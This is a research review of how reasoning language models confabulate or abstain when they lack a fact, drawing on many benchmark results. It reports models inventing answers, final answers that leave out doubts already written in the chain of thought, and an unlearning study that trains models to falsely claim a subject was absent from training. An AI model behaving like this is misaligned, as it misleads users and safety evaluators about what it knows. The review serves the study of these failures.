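# Confabulation and abstention when reasoning models lack a needed fact

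## What can a model do when it lacks a fact it needs?

When a large language model lacks a fact it needs to answer a question, it can say that it does not know, which researchers call abstention. It can also give a specific answer, such as a date, name or figure, in the same assured tone as a correct one. If that answer is wrong and nothing the model learned supports it, it is a confabulation. "Hallucination" is a more common but looser term. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) applies it to plausible but false statements in general, and benchmarks use it for percentages with quite different denominators.

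In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which developers train them to do mostly through reinforcement learning (training by reward). This extra step may help a model notice that it lacks a fact, but it also gives the model room to reason its way to an unsupported answer. The model's response matters more when the missing fact is dangerous. Developers can remove text on a hazardous subject before they train a model. When asked about that subject, the model may then admit that it doesn't know, refuse to answer or invent something. An invented answer might waste the time of someone who intends harm,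 but it might also mislead the people who test how dangerous the model is.

### How a model holds facts, and what training adds or removes

Nobody types facts into a language model. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer adjusts billions of numerical weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next word across an enormous body of text, and facts settle into the weights as a by-product. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) traces this picture to a proposal of 2019 about BERT, an early language model. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) then offered a mechanism. It lies in the feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that process each position in the text separately, and its formula is short:

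FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is a list of numbers that represents the text so far, K holds a set of patterns ("keys"), V holds what the layer adds when a pattern matches ("values"), and f is a simple function that lets only strong enough matches through. A sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge matches certain keys, and the corresponding values make words such as "San Francisco" more likely. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the layer to a switchboard whose wiring is fixed by pretraining. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) tested this idea by making a small change to the weights of one such layer, which directly inserted a new association.

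A language model has no equivalent of the empty result a database returns when a record is absent, because its last step always turns its layers' output into a probability for every possible next word. "I don't know" is therefore an answer the model must generate like any other, and it has to be more probable than the plausible dates or names the model could give instead.

Reasoning training comes after pretraining and mostly rewards method. Developers usually run it on mathematics, code and tool use, where a program can check the result, so it adds few facts. It does change how well a model recalls the facts it already has. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) held stored knowledge constant by using models whose reasoning they could switch on and off. The same model answered more simple factual questions correctly with reasoning on. Part of the gain did not depend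 on the content of the reasoning. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on a set of hard trivia questions still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. The rest of the gain came mainly from the model listing related facts, which made the right answer easier to recall. However, chains of thought that contained invented facts were substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer. Models also don't use reasoning to recall facts as well as they could. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding a cue to the prompt raised one open model's recall by a little over one percentage point on two trivia benchmarks and did not help on mathematics.

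Pretraining data filtering removes documents on a subject before training so that the model never learns their contents, whereas ordinary safety training teaches an already trained model to decline and leaves the knowledge in place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text related to dual-use biology. Their stronger filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They chose to remove too much rather than too little, so harmless facts on neighbouring subjects were removed too. The filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt. Such a filter creates a gap in the model's memory but leaves its general ability to write fluently about biology intact.

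### Five ways for a fact to be missing

The most relevant case here is a fact the model cannot recall from its weights because it was never in the training data, such as an event after the data's cutoff date, a private detail, an unpublished measurement, or anything a filter removed.

Other facts did appear in training, but too rarely. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining text appear exactly once, a base model (one that has only been pretrained) can be expected to get at least 20% of the birthdays wrong. A single mention gives the model very little to distinguish the true date from the 364 false ones.

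A model may also have learned a fact but fail to retrieve it. To distinguish this from never having learned the fact, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a test of 2,150 Wikipedia facts. They count a fact as encoded if the model, shown the original passage up to the point where the fact appears, supplies it correctly more than half the time without thinking. They count it as known only if the model also answers four differently worded questions about it, two of them with subject and object swapped. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall between a quarter and a third of them without thinking, and still missed 11–12% with it. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from little-read pages and 99.5% from popular ones, while its recall of the encoded facts fell from 84.6% for popular pages to 63.3% for little-read ones. The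 high encoding rate for little-read pages seems to conflict with the bound on rare facts, but page views are only a rough measure of rarity, and a little-read article may still appear many times in a training set. Developers also have every reason to train on Wikipedia, so the result is weak evidence about facts that no training document contained.

Sometimes the user leaves out a condition that the answer depends on, or asks something ambiguous. In other cases nobody could find out the fact, or it does not exist, as when the question is about an invented person.

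Many studies of abstention test these last two kinds. *AbstentionBench* (2025) scores models on questions that have no answer or that a model cannot answer as written. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem has no solution but fail to say so. These results are evidence of a habit of answering no matter what, but they apply only partly to facts absent from training. A careful reader can tell from an unsolvable problem that it has no solution, whereas a question about a real birthday the model never learned looks exactly like a question about one it did. The model has to detect the missing fact from the weakness of its own recall.

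### Facts a model can work out and facts it cannot

OpenAI's article uses pets' birthdays to explain why some errors persist however much a model is trained. Given enough labelled photographs, an algorithm learns to tell cats from dogs because cats resemble one another, but it can't learn to predict a pet's date of birth because nothing in the picture is connected with the date. Such facts are underivable, meaning that a model can't work them out from general principles and knows them only if it has learned them. Arbitrary measured values are also underivable.

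Kalai and colleagues also asked models how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". The answer is one, but DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten separate trials. A model can derive this fact by spelling out the word letter by letter in its chain of thought, even if no training document stated it. A wrong answer here reflects a failure of method, so more thinking is a sensible remedy.

Consistent with this distinction, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that a reasoning model had failed to recall directly in Calderon and colleagues' tests, but only 5–20% of the facts it had not encoded. They call the latter successes "inference without encoding" and attribute them to deduction from other facts, educated guessing, or facts that their encoding test had missed. They consider this route less reliable and warn that relying on it may encourage hallucination.

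Many facts are only partly derivable. One benchmark question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. A model that knows some chemistry might reason its way to an approximate value, but it would need the reference table to get 24.8. Whether a model can derive a fact also depends on what else it learned. A filter that removes whole training documents probably removes the premises for deducing a fact along with the fact itself.

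### The possible replies

A model that lacks a fact can still answer correctly if the fact can be derived. If it can't be, the model can be right only by a lucky guess, with odds of 1 in 365 for a birthday, and a wrong guess is a confabulation. A lucky guess looks the same as knowledge, and the usual way to tell them apart is to repeat the question. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asked a model the same question 100 times and found that the answers it gave more often were more likely to be correct. The three different birthdays a model gave for Kalai fail this check.

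A model can also give a hedged answer instead of answering outright or declining, and benchmarks grade hedged answers differently. SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues' benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, counts a reply that contradicts the reference answer as incorrect even when the model says it is not sure. AbstentionBench treats strong expressions of uncertainty as abstention. The same hedged wrong answer could therefore count as an error in one study and as an abstention in another.

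How often a model abstains also depends on the prompt's instructions, so an abstention rate describes a model under a particular instruction. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) tests models under instructions ranging from one that forbids leaving a question unanswered to one that prefers no answer over the risk of a wrong one.

The last possible reply is a safety refusal, in which the model declines because the content could do harm, whether or not it has the answer. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) counts this as abstention, along with "I don't know". *RefusalBench* (2025) separates refusals based on policy from refusals due to a lack of reliable information. This distinction matters for hazardous subjects, because only the second kind is supposed to indicate that the model lacks a needed fact.

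A reader may be unable to tell from a model's output whether it lacks a fact or is withholding it. The reply "I'm unable to provide an answer to that" fits either case. It comes from a list of about two dozen stock replies in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a paper on unlearning, which means making a trained model lose or withhold something it was taught. Another reply on the list claims that the subject was not in the training data, so developers can train a model to claim ignorance of material it did see. Conversely, a model that refuses a dangerous question on principle may not have known the answer.

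Access to a model's internals helps somewhat in telling refusals for lack of knowledge from refusals on safety grounds. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 matched sets of prompts, each with one question about something fictitious or unsupported, one about a real but sensitive target, and a harmless twin for each. They ran these through six versions of three small open models and measured how the internal state shifted between each refused prompt and its twin. The shifts for the two kinds of refusal pointed in broadly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 (1 would mean identical directions). A classifier trained only on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, while one trained only on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with 58–63% accuracy, not far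 above chance. Signals specific to one kind of refusal appeared mainly in the later layers, but a chatbot user can't see them.

### Counting the replies

Most benchmarks sort answers into correct (c), wrong (w) and not attempted (a), and some add partially correct (p). Here each letter stands for a percentage of all questions. Accuracy is c. Accuracy on attempted questions is c / (c + w), which ignores abstentions. The net score is c − w, so a wrong answer cancels a right one and an abstention counts as zero. Wei and colleagues describe a general version in which the penalty for an error can be any number. With a penalty of nine points, a model must be right on at least 90% of its attempts to avoid a negative score.

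Sources define the hallucination rate differently, so each use of the term needs attribution. OpenAI uses it for w, the share of all questions answered wrongly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a 6,000-question benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, defines it as w / (w + p + a), the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. This measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of holding back when it fails to give the correct one. The current edition, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, keeps that formula and also reports c − w as Net Score.

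OpenAI's article gives SimpleQA results for two of its smaller reasoning models, o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. SimpleQA has no partial category, so p is zero.

| Measure | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 24 / 99 = 24% | 22 / 48 = 46% |
| Net score | 24 − 75 = −51 | 22 − 26 = −4 |
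| Hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis's formula) | 75 / 76 = 99% | 26 / 78 = 33% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate but does far worse on every other measure. The two models seem to know about the same amount but differ in whether they guess. The newer model's net score is still below zero, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would beat both models on net score despite being useless. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their index.

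To abstain well, rather than just often, a model needs to be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Wei and colleagues asked models to attach a percentage to each answer and found that they consistently overstated their confidence. In the table, o4-mini attempted 51 more questions in every hundred than gpt-5-thinking-mini and got 2 more right and 49 more wrong, so roughly 4% of its extra guesses were correct. This estimate assumes that the two models know much the same facts, which their accuracy suggests but does not prove. SimpleQA also does not show why o4-mini lacked the facts it guessed at. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the benchmark's 4,326 questions, so many of the missing facts were probably in the training data, but appeared too rarely for the model to learn or could not be recalled.

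## Do reasoning models make up more answers than other models?

The question goes back to April 2025, when OpenAI (2025) published the system card (a developer's report on a model's safety tests) for two new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. One of the tests, PersonQA, asks questions about people that can be answered from public facts. According to the card, o3 hallucinated on 33% of the questions and o4-mini on 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1. But o3 also had the highest accuracy, at 59%, followed by o1 at 47% and o4-mini at 36%.

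OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. It observed that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more correct and more incorrect ones. OpenAI couldn't explain why and called for more research.

The card does not define its hallucination rate exactly. On SimpleQA, o3's accuracy of 49% and hallucination rate of 51% add up to 100%, and o4-mini's 20% and 79% add up to 99%, so accuracy and hallucination rate are probably both shares of all questions. If the same is true of PersonQA, the remaining percentage is the share of questions a model declined to answer, and the other measures can be calculated from these figures.

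| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Wrong | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Held back | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 75% | 64% | 43% |
| Net score | 31 | 26 | −12 |

o3 attempted 29 more questions in every hundred than o1 and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. If the two models know about the same amount, around 41% of o3's extra answers were correct, which is far too many for blind guessing. o3 seems to have answered many questions on which it had some idea and o1 would have held back. Someone who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one would still do slightly better with o1. On SimpleQA the gap was smaller, with o3 wrong on 51% of questions and o1 on 44%.

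These figures show that one reasoning model can guess much more often than its predecessor. They can't show that reasoning causes models to make up answers, because OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train all three models to reason. A fairer test would compare two models that differ only in reasoning.

### Before and after reasoning training

*AbstentionBench*, from Meta's research lab, includes two such pairs, each made up of an ordinary model and the same model after further training to reason, so the architecture and pretraining data stay the same. DeepSeek R1 Distill is Llama 3.3 70B after training on the output of a stronger model, DeepSeek's full R1. s1.1 is Qwen 2.5 32B after fine-tuning for reasoning. *AbstentionBench* tests these four models and 16 others on 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. In one example, a user asks how much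 of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

The paper's main measure is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. It fell from 66% for Llama 3.3 to 46% for R1 Distill, and from 71% for Qwen 2.5 to 43% for s1.1. The paper reports the average drop as 24%, but the figure is in percentage points. In relative terms, the two reasoning models abstained on 30% and 39% fewer of these questions than their non-reasoning counterparts. Their accuracy on answerable questions rose by three and five points, so the training had worked as intended.

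The losses also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers train reasoning models most. The researchers took standard exam and word problems and deleted everything before the final question, including the information needed to answer it. The reasoning models often made up the missing context and solved the resulting problem. Their chains of thought contained more expressions of uncertainty than their final answers, which often left out doubts the models had already written down.

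Allowing more thinking did not consistently improve abstention. The researchers capped s1.1's reasoning at between 512 and 4,096 tokens (word fragments). With a higher cap, its accuracy rose, but its abstention recall stayed flat on one set of word problems and fell on another. R1 Distill behaved similarly on two of the four mathematics and science sets, and on the other two it usually stopped thinking well before the cap. OpenAI's o1 showed no consistent pattern. On the unanswerable science questions it abstained 63% of the time at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high, and on two mathematics sets its recall changed by at most three points.

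o1 is also an exception to the main result. Across all datasets it abstained on 66% of unanswerable questions, close to the 69% of GPT-4o, an ordinary model from the same company. The two are not a controlled pair, but reasoning training had clearly not cost o1 anything like the 20 to 28 points that the open models lost.

The benchmark also includes Tülu 3, an open series of models saved after each stage of training, which helps to show where abstention gets worse. The stages are supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), preference optimisation (learning which of two answers people prefer) and reinforcement learning on checkable answers, as in reasoning training. The researchers report that the last stage degraded abstention, which prompted them to study reasoning models. In their averages, however, recall fell only from 67% to 66% in the 70-billion-parameter version and from 53%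 to 51% in the 8-billion one. Accuracy also barely changed, so this stage involved only a small amount of reasoning training. The largest drop in recall came earlier, during supervised fine-tuning, when it fell sharply but only on questions with missing context. The researchers suspect that the training examples contained too few questions of this kind.

Some features of the experiment may exaggerate the gap between the pairs. The researchers added the words "Final Answer" after the two reasoning models' chains of thought, which encourages a definite reply, but gave the ordinary models no such cue. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention. It matched human labels on 88% of a test sample and caught 83% of the abstentions, but the sample contained only replies from two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. If reasoning models hedge in a different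 style, the judge may miss more of their abstentions. Errors of this size could explain a 20-point drop only if nearly all of them fell on one side of the comparison, so the effect is probably real but may be smaller than measured.

Both pairs date from early 2025, and few of the benchmark's questions concern a fact the model lacks. The closest are in FreshQA, where the correct answer changed after the models' training data ended. On these questions, the more accurate models tended to abstain less. Across the whole benchmark, a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that described when to abstain raised abstention in both kinds of model without making them decline many questions they could answer.

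### Questions about things that do not exist

Questions about fictitious things test invention more directly, because any information in the reply must be made up. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built 62,411 fictitious names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" from "nuclear chemistry". They discarded any name that occurred in a web corpus of more than two trillion tokens. Their hallucination rate is the share of replies that are not abstentions.

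The wording of the question strongly affects how often models make up answers. When Jung and Gonen asked six widely used ordinary models whether the fictitious thing existed, the models treated it as real in 16.2% of replies. The rate rose to 33.4% when they asked what it meant, a question that presupposes there is something to explain. The reasoning models were especially sensitive to this difference. The table gives hallucination rates on fictitious technical terms for a selection of the models.

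| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.6% | 10.9% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low effort | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium effort | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 59.0% |
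| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 2.3% | 15.8% |

GPT-OSS (an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI) and DeepSeek-R1 almost always recognised a fictitious term when asked directly, but they described it at length when the question took it for granted. Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more, in line with AbstentionBench and with a 2025 study by Yao and colleagues, *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*

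Jung and Gonen's own data only weakly support the claim that reasoning models make up more answers. They did not compare either reasoning model with the ordinary model it came from, and most of the ordinary models they tested are much smaller. Size alone can raise the rate. Llama 3 invented a meaning for 26.4% of the terms at 8 billion parameters and 50.9% at 70 billion. Gemma 3, which is not one of their reasoning models, did worse than both reasoning models on nearly every type of question. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before it answers, but Jung and Gonen list it with the proprietary models, and it invented far less than the two open reasoning models.

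GPT-OSS made up answers less often at medium effort than at low effort, which runs against the idea that more thinking leads to more invention. But at medium and high effort it often ran out of tokens before answering, and the figures count only completed replies, so the low-effort and medium-effort rows may cover somewhat different questions.

Replies that abstain in this test can also contain made-up information. Jung and Gonen checked 64 such replies by hand and found that 23 went on to make specific claims about related subjects. In 11 of those 23, some of the added information was false or referred to something that did not exist.

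### The same model with thinking switched on and off

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, tested three models with and without thinking. They wrote 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and another language model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The models had to cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge looked up the sources, reading the full text where necessary, and marked a claim as hallucinated if the source did not exist or did not support it. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail, except in programming, where it is the share of replies that contain an invented package or function, or something similar. None of the models in the table had web search.

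| Subject | GPT-5 | GPT-5, thinking | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2, thinking | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 52.8% | 46.9% | 46.4% | 33.5% | 56.4% | 55.7% |
| Research | 91.1% | 87.3% | 79.4% | 75.3% | 90.1% | 88.6% |
| Medicine | 92.8% | 83.8% | 72.7% | 74.0% | 89.0% | 88.1% |
| Programming | 50.3% | 41.2% | 36.8% | 32.2% | 67.8% | 74.6% |
| Average | 71.8% | 64.8% | 58.8% | 53.8% | 75.8% | 76.8% |

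Thinking lowered the average rate by seven points in GPT-5 and by five in GPT-5.2, where most of the drop came from law. In DeepSeek-V3.2 it made no real difference, except in programming, where the rate rose by almost seven points. The rates are high for every model because each must recall what a particular judgment or paper says and cannot look it up. With web search, GPT-5.2's average fell from 53.8% to 38.2%, a much larger drop than thinking brought.

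GPT-5.2 also made more claims when it thought. On the legal questions, the number of claims available for checking rose from 1,267 without thinking to 1,477 at high effort, close to the maximum of 1,500. OpenAI had attributed o3's errors to the number of claims it made, but GPT-5.2 made more claims with thinking and a smaller share of them were false. The legal hallucination rate fell between no thinking and low effort, but did not fall steadily after that. It was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

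The judge agreed with the consensus of two human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. On whether a source existed, the judge matched the consensus on 97% of decisions, and the annotators matched each other on 93.5%. On whether the source supported the claim, the figures were 88% and 92.5%. The check covered about 120 claims from one subject, so it is weaker evidence of the judge's reliability in law or medicine.

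A long answer with citations gives a model few chances to say that it doesn't know. Fan and colleagues therefore ran a second test with 350 short questions, and the models abstained far more often. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with thinking than without, especially on obscure subjects, while DeepSeek abstained less with thinking. Fan and colleagues suggest that "effective thinking" makes a model more aware of the limits of its knowledge. This is plausible, but they have no measure of effectiveness that is independent of the abstention results.

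These comparisons also measure something different from AbstentionBench. DeepSeek-V3.2 and the GPT-5 models have had reasoning training whether or not the user switches thinking on, so the table shows the effect of thinking in models already trained to reason, while AbstentionBench's pairs show the effect of the training itself. Both studies could be right if reasoning training makes a model more inclined to guess and thinking then corrects some of the guesses.

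### Obscure facts and fictitious ones

For the short questions about works of art and research papers, Fan and colleagues wrote two sets from the same templates. One set covered real but obscure items, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The other covered items they had made up. A model might have to give the dimensions of a real painting called "Surface 6", or name the gallery that represents an invented artwork.

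The models abstained more often on the fictitious items and struggled more with the real ones. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which usually contains some trace of an obscure real title but no consistent trace of a made-up one. The model recognises the real title and has a fair chance of being right, so it guesses. A model whose training data never mentioned a subject may therefore be safer to ask about it than a model whose data mentioned it once or twice.

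This is compatible with Jung and Gonen's claim that fictitious concepts can stand in for rare ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, they found that abstention on fictitious concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with abstention on rare real concepts, against 0.322 for common ones. Models that abstain a lot on fictitious concepts therefore tend to abstain a lot on rare ones too, but every model could still abstain less on the rare concepts than on the fictitious ones. Tests with fictitious names are useful for ranking models, but they probably underestimate how much a model will invent about real subjects that it partly knows.

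### The leading models in late 2026

For newer models, the best evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of questions about real facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the first version with v1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on v1.1 for that reason alone, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

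On 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and no Gemini model was in the top three. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Carbon with 11% and Command A+ with 14%. The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers.

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but it was much more likely to give a wrong answer when it lacked the right one. It answered 68% of the questions correctly, and its net score of 46 means that it answered about 22% wrongly. The remaining 10% or so were partial answers and abstentions, so its hallucination rate, the share of questions not answered correctly that it answered wrongly, is roughly 69%. Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about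 59% correctly and 5% wrongly, and partly answered or did not attempt the rest.

Press reports have confused the Gemini figures. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives Carbon a rate that matches the 4% listed for Argon on Artificial Analysis's page. Voss cites a 7 November update, so the figure may have been revised, but a mix-up of the two names is more likely. Voss also describes 4.2% as the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly, which fits Argon. Argon is not among the top three on net score, so it can have answered at most about 48% correctly. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the least likely to hallucinate, apparently because of its net score, which also rewards knowledge.

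Argon's low rate is not due to short reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon averaged 62,000 output tokens per task on a broader set of tests, more than twice the 27,000 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had the same overall score. It attributes Argon's gains partly to fewer hallucinations.

### Reasoning itself or a model's particular training

Models that reason heavily differ widely in how often they invent answers, which suggests that reasoning itself isn't the cause. At high settings of thinking effort, Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, while Fable 5.1 has a rate of roughly 69%.

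Rates also change sharply between versions of the same model. On the older edition of the benchmark, the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, both reasoning models, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. The improvement may not extend to other tasks, because in the outlet's initial fact-checking tests the newer model verified only about a quarter of the statements, fewer than its predecessor.

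General ability does not reliably predict how often a model makes up answers either. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reported that xAI's Grok 4.20 set a record on the same older edition by giving a wrong answer only about one time in five when it lacked the right one. With reasoning switched on, it scored 48 on Artificial Analysis's general index, nine points behind the leaders.

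Training unrelated to reasoning can change the hallucination rate just as much. Jung and Gonen compared three models specialised in medicine or law with the general models they were built from, using fictitious terms from the relevant field. Medical training cut one model's hallucination rate from 90% to 47% and raised another's from 67% to 76%. Legal training raised a third model's rate from 64% to 90%. Since ordinary fine-tuning can shift a model's rate by 26 or 43 points, a difference of 20 to 28 points after reasoning training may come from the example answers the model learned to imitate, which perhaps seldom included an admission of ignorance, rather than from the reasoning.

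The two pairs in *AbstentionBench* are still the best evidence that reasoning training can do harm, because they hold the original model constant and the losses are large. But they involve only two open models from one period, and the small change in Tülu 3 suggests that reinforcement learning with checkable answers need not have this effect, at least in small amounts. The results for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 show that the benefit of thinking also differs between developers. On this evidence, how a developer trained a model explains more of the variation than whether the model reasons.

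It is still unknown how much reasoning training contributes to made-up answers in the newest models. None of these studies tested a leading 2026 model before and after that training. Outside researchers cannot run this comparison on proprietary models because only the developer has the earlier version.

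## Does longer thinking lead to an admission or an invention?

Outside researchers can't undo a model's reasoning training, but they can change its thinking effort. This leaves the model's stored knowledge the same, so any change in its answers comes from the thinking. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) ran this experiment on 14 reasoning models in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, where "test-time scaling" means spending more computation on each answer after training has ended.

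The researchers raised the models' thinking effort in three ways. OpenAI's models and Grok-3 mini have an effort setting with levels such as low and high. Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 have an adjustable budget of thinking tokens. For the open DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Qwen3 models, the researchers added the word "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop thinking, to make it continue. None of the models could search the web. The questions came from SimpleQA, FACTS Parametric and FRAMES. FACTS Parametric has questions like those people type into a search engine, such as "highest hockey stadium in india", and FRAMES has questions that combine several facts.

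The prompt told models to answer only when sure and to say "I don't know" otherwise. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of the questions, so Zhao and colleagues gave those two a prompt that did not mention abstention. The study's hallucination ratio is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, the same measure OpenAI uses.

### More thinking mostly changes how often a model answers

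Longer thinking changed accuracy little in most models. o4-mini produced more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, yet answered almost the same share of questions correctly. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained three to five percentage points on FRAMES between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort. The Gemini 2.5 models gained over six points on SimpleQA when their thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, largely because the smallest budgets ran out before the models finished reasoning. Doubling the budget from there did not help.

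The number of wrong answers changed more. As the models reasoned longer on SimpleQA, the hallucination ratio rose by 9 points in GPT-5, 12 in o3-mini, more than 15 in GPT-5 mini and 25 in gpt-oss-20b. It fell by 4.4 points in Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

To explain these shifts, Zhao and colleagues looked at questions that a model answered wrongly at one level of effort but not at another, and checked what it had done instead. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new wrong answers at high effort were on questions it had declined at low effort, and the other 5% were on questions it had answered correctly. Since its accuracy did not rise consistently, nearly all of the extra attempts must have failed. When Grok-3 mini stopped answering a question wrongly at higher effort, it abstained 93.1% of the time. More thinking therefore made gpt-oss-20b less likely to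 decline and Grok-3 mini more likely to.

Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES was an exception. When its budget rose from 256 to 512 tokens, 71.5% of the replies that stopped being wrong became correct. These questions take several steps, and with the smaller budget the model had run out of tokens before finishing them.

Turning thinking on had larger effects than extending it. The table compares six models on SimpleQA without thinking and with a modest amount of it. The abstention rates and net scores are calculated from Zhao and colleagues' figures for correct and wrong answers.

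| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55.4% → 43.7% | −4.4 → 26.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% | −67.4 → −18.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 29.5% | −16.5 → −25.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 39.5% → 27.8% | −14.5 → −20.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% | −73.3 → −26.7 |
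| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 47.4% → 63.5% | −44.6 → −29.7 |

Thinking did not help the two Qwen models answer more questions correctly, but it made them decline far more often, which is what a model should do when it lacks the facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered more questions correctly with thinking, but it also gave wrong answers to many questions it had declined without thinking. GPT-5 improved on both counts.

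These models all date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently. *HALLUHARD*, *PHANTOMBENCH* and *AbstentionBench* also gave mixed results on whether more thinking helps.

The results also don't show that improving reasoning makes models less factually reliable. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and reports, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a strict test, which requires that a single change improve reasoning and reduce reliability while everything else stays the same. They found no such case in the 58 sources they checked.

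### What thinking can do for a fact

Thinking helps most when a fact is in the model's memory but hard to reach. In an example from Gekhman and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the earlier kings and reached the right one. The researchers then took the facts from its chain of thought, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning off. It answered correctly again, but failed when they replaced the facts with meaningless filler of similar length.

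The researchers also sampled 100 answers to each question and checked whether any was correct. In some cases reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions with at least one correct answer, so it can bring out facts the model almost never produces without it. Multi-step questions did not clearly gain more than simple ones, which suggests most of the benefit comes from better recall.

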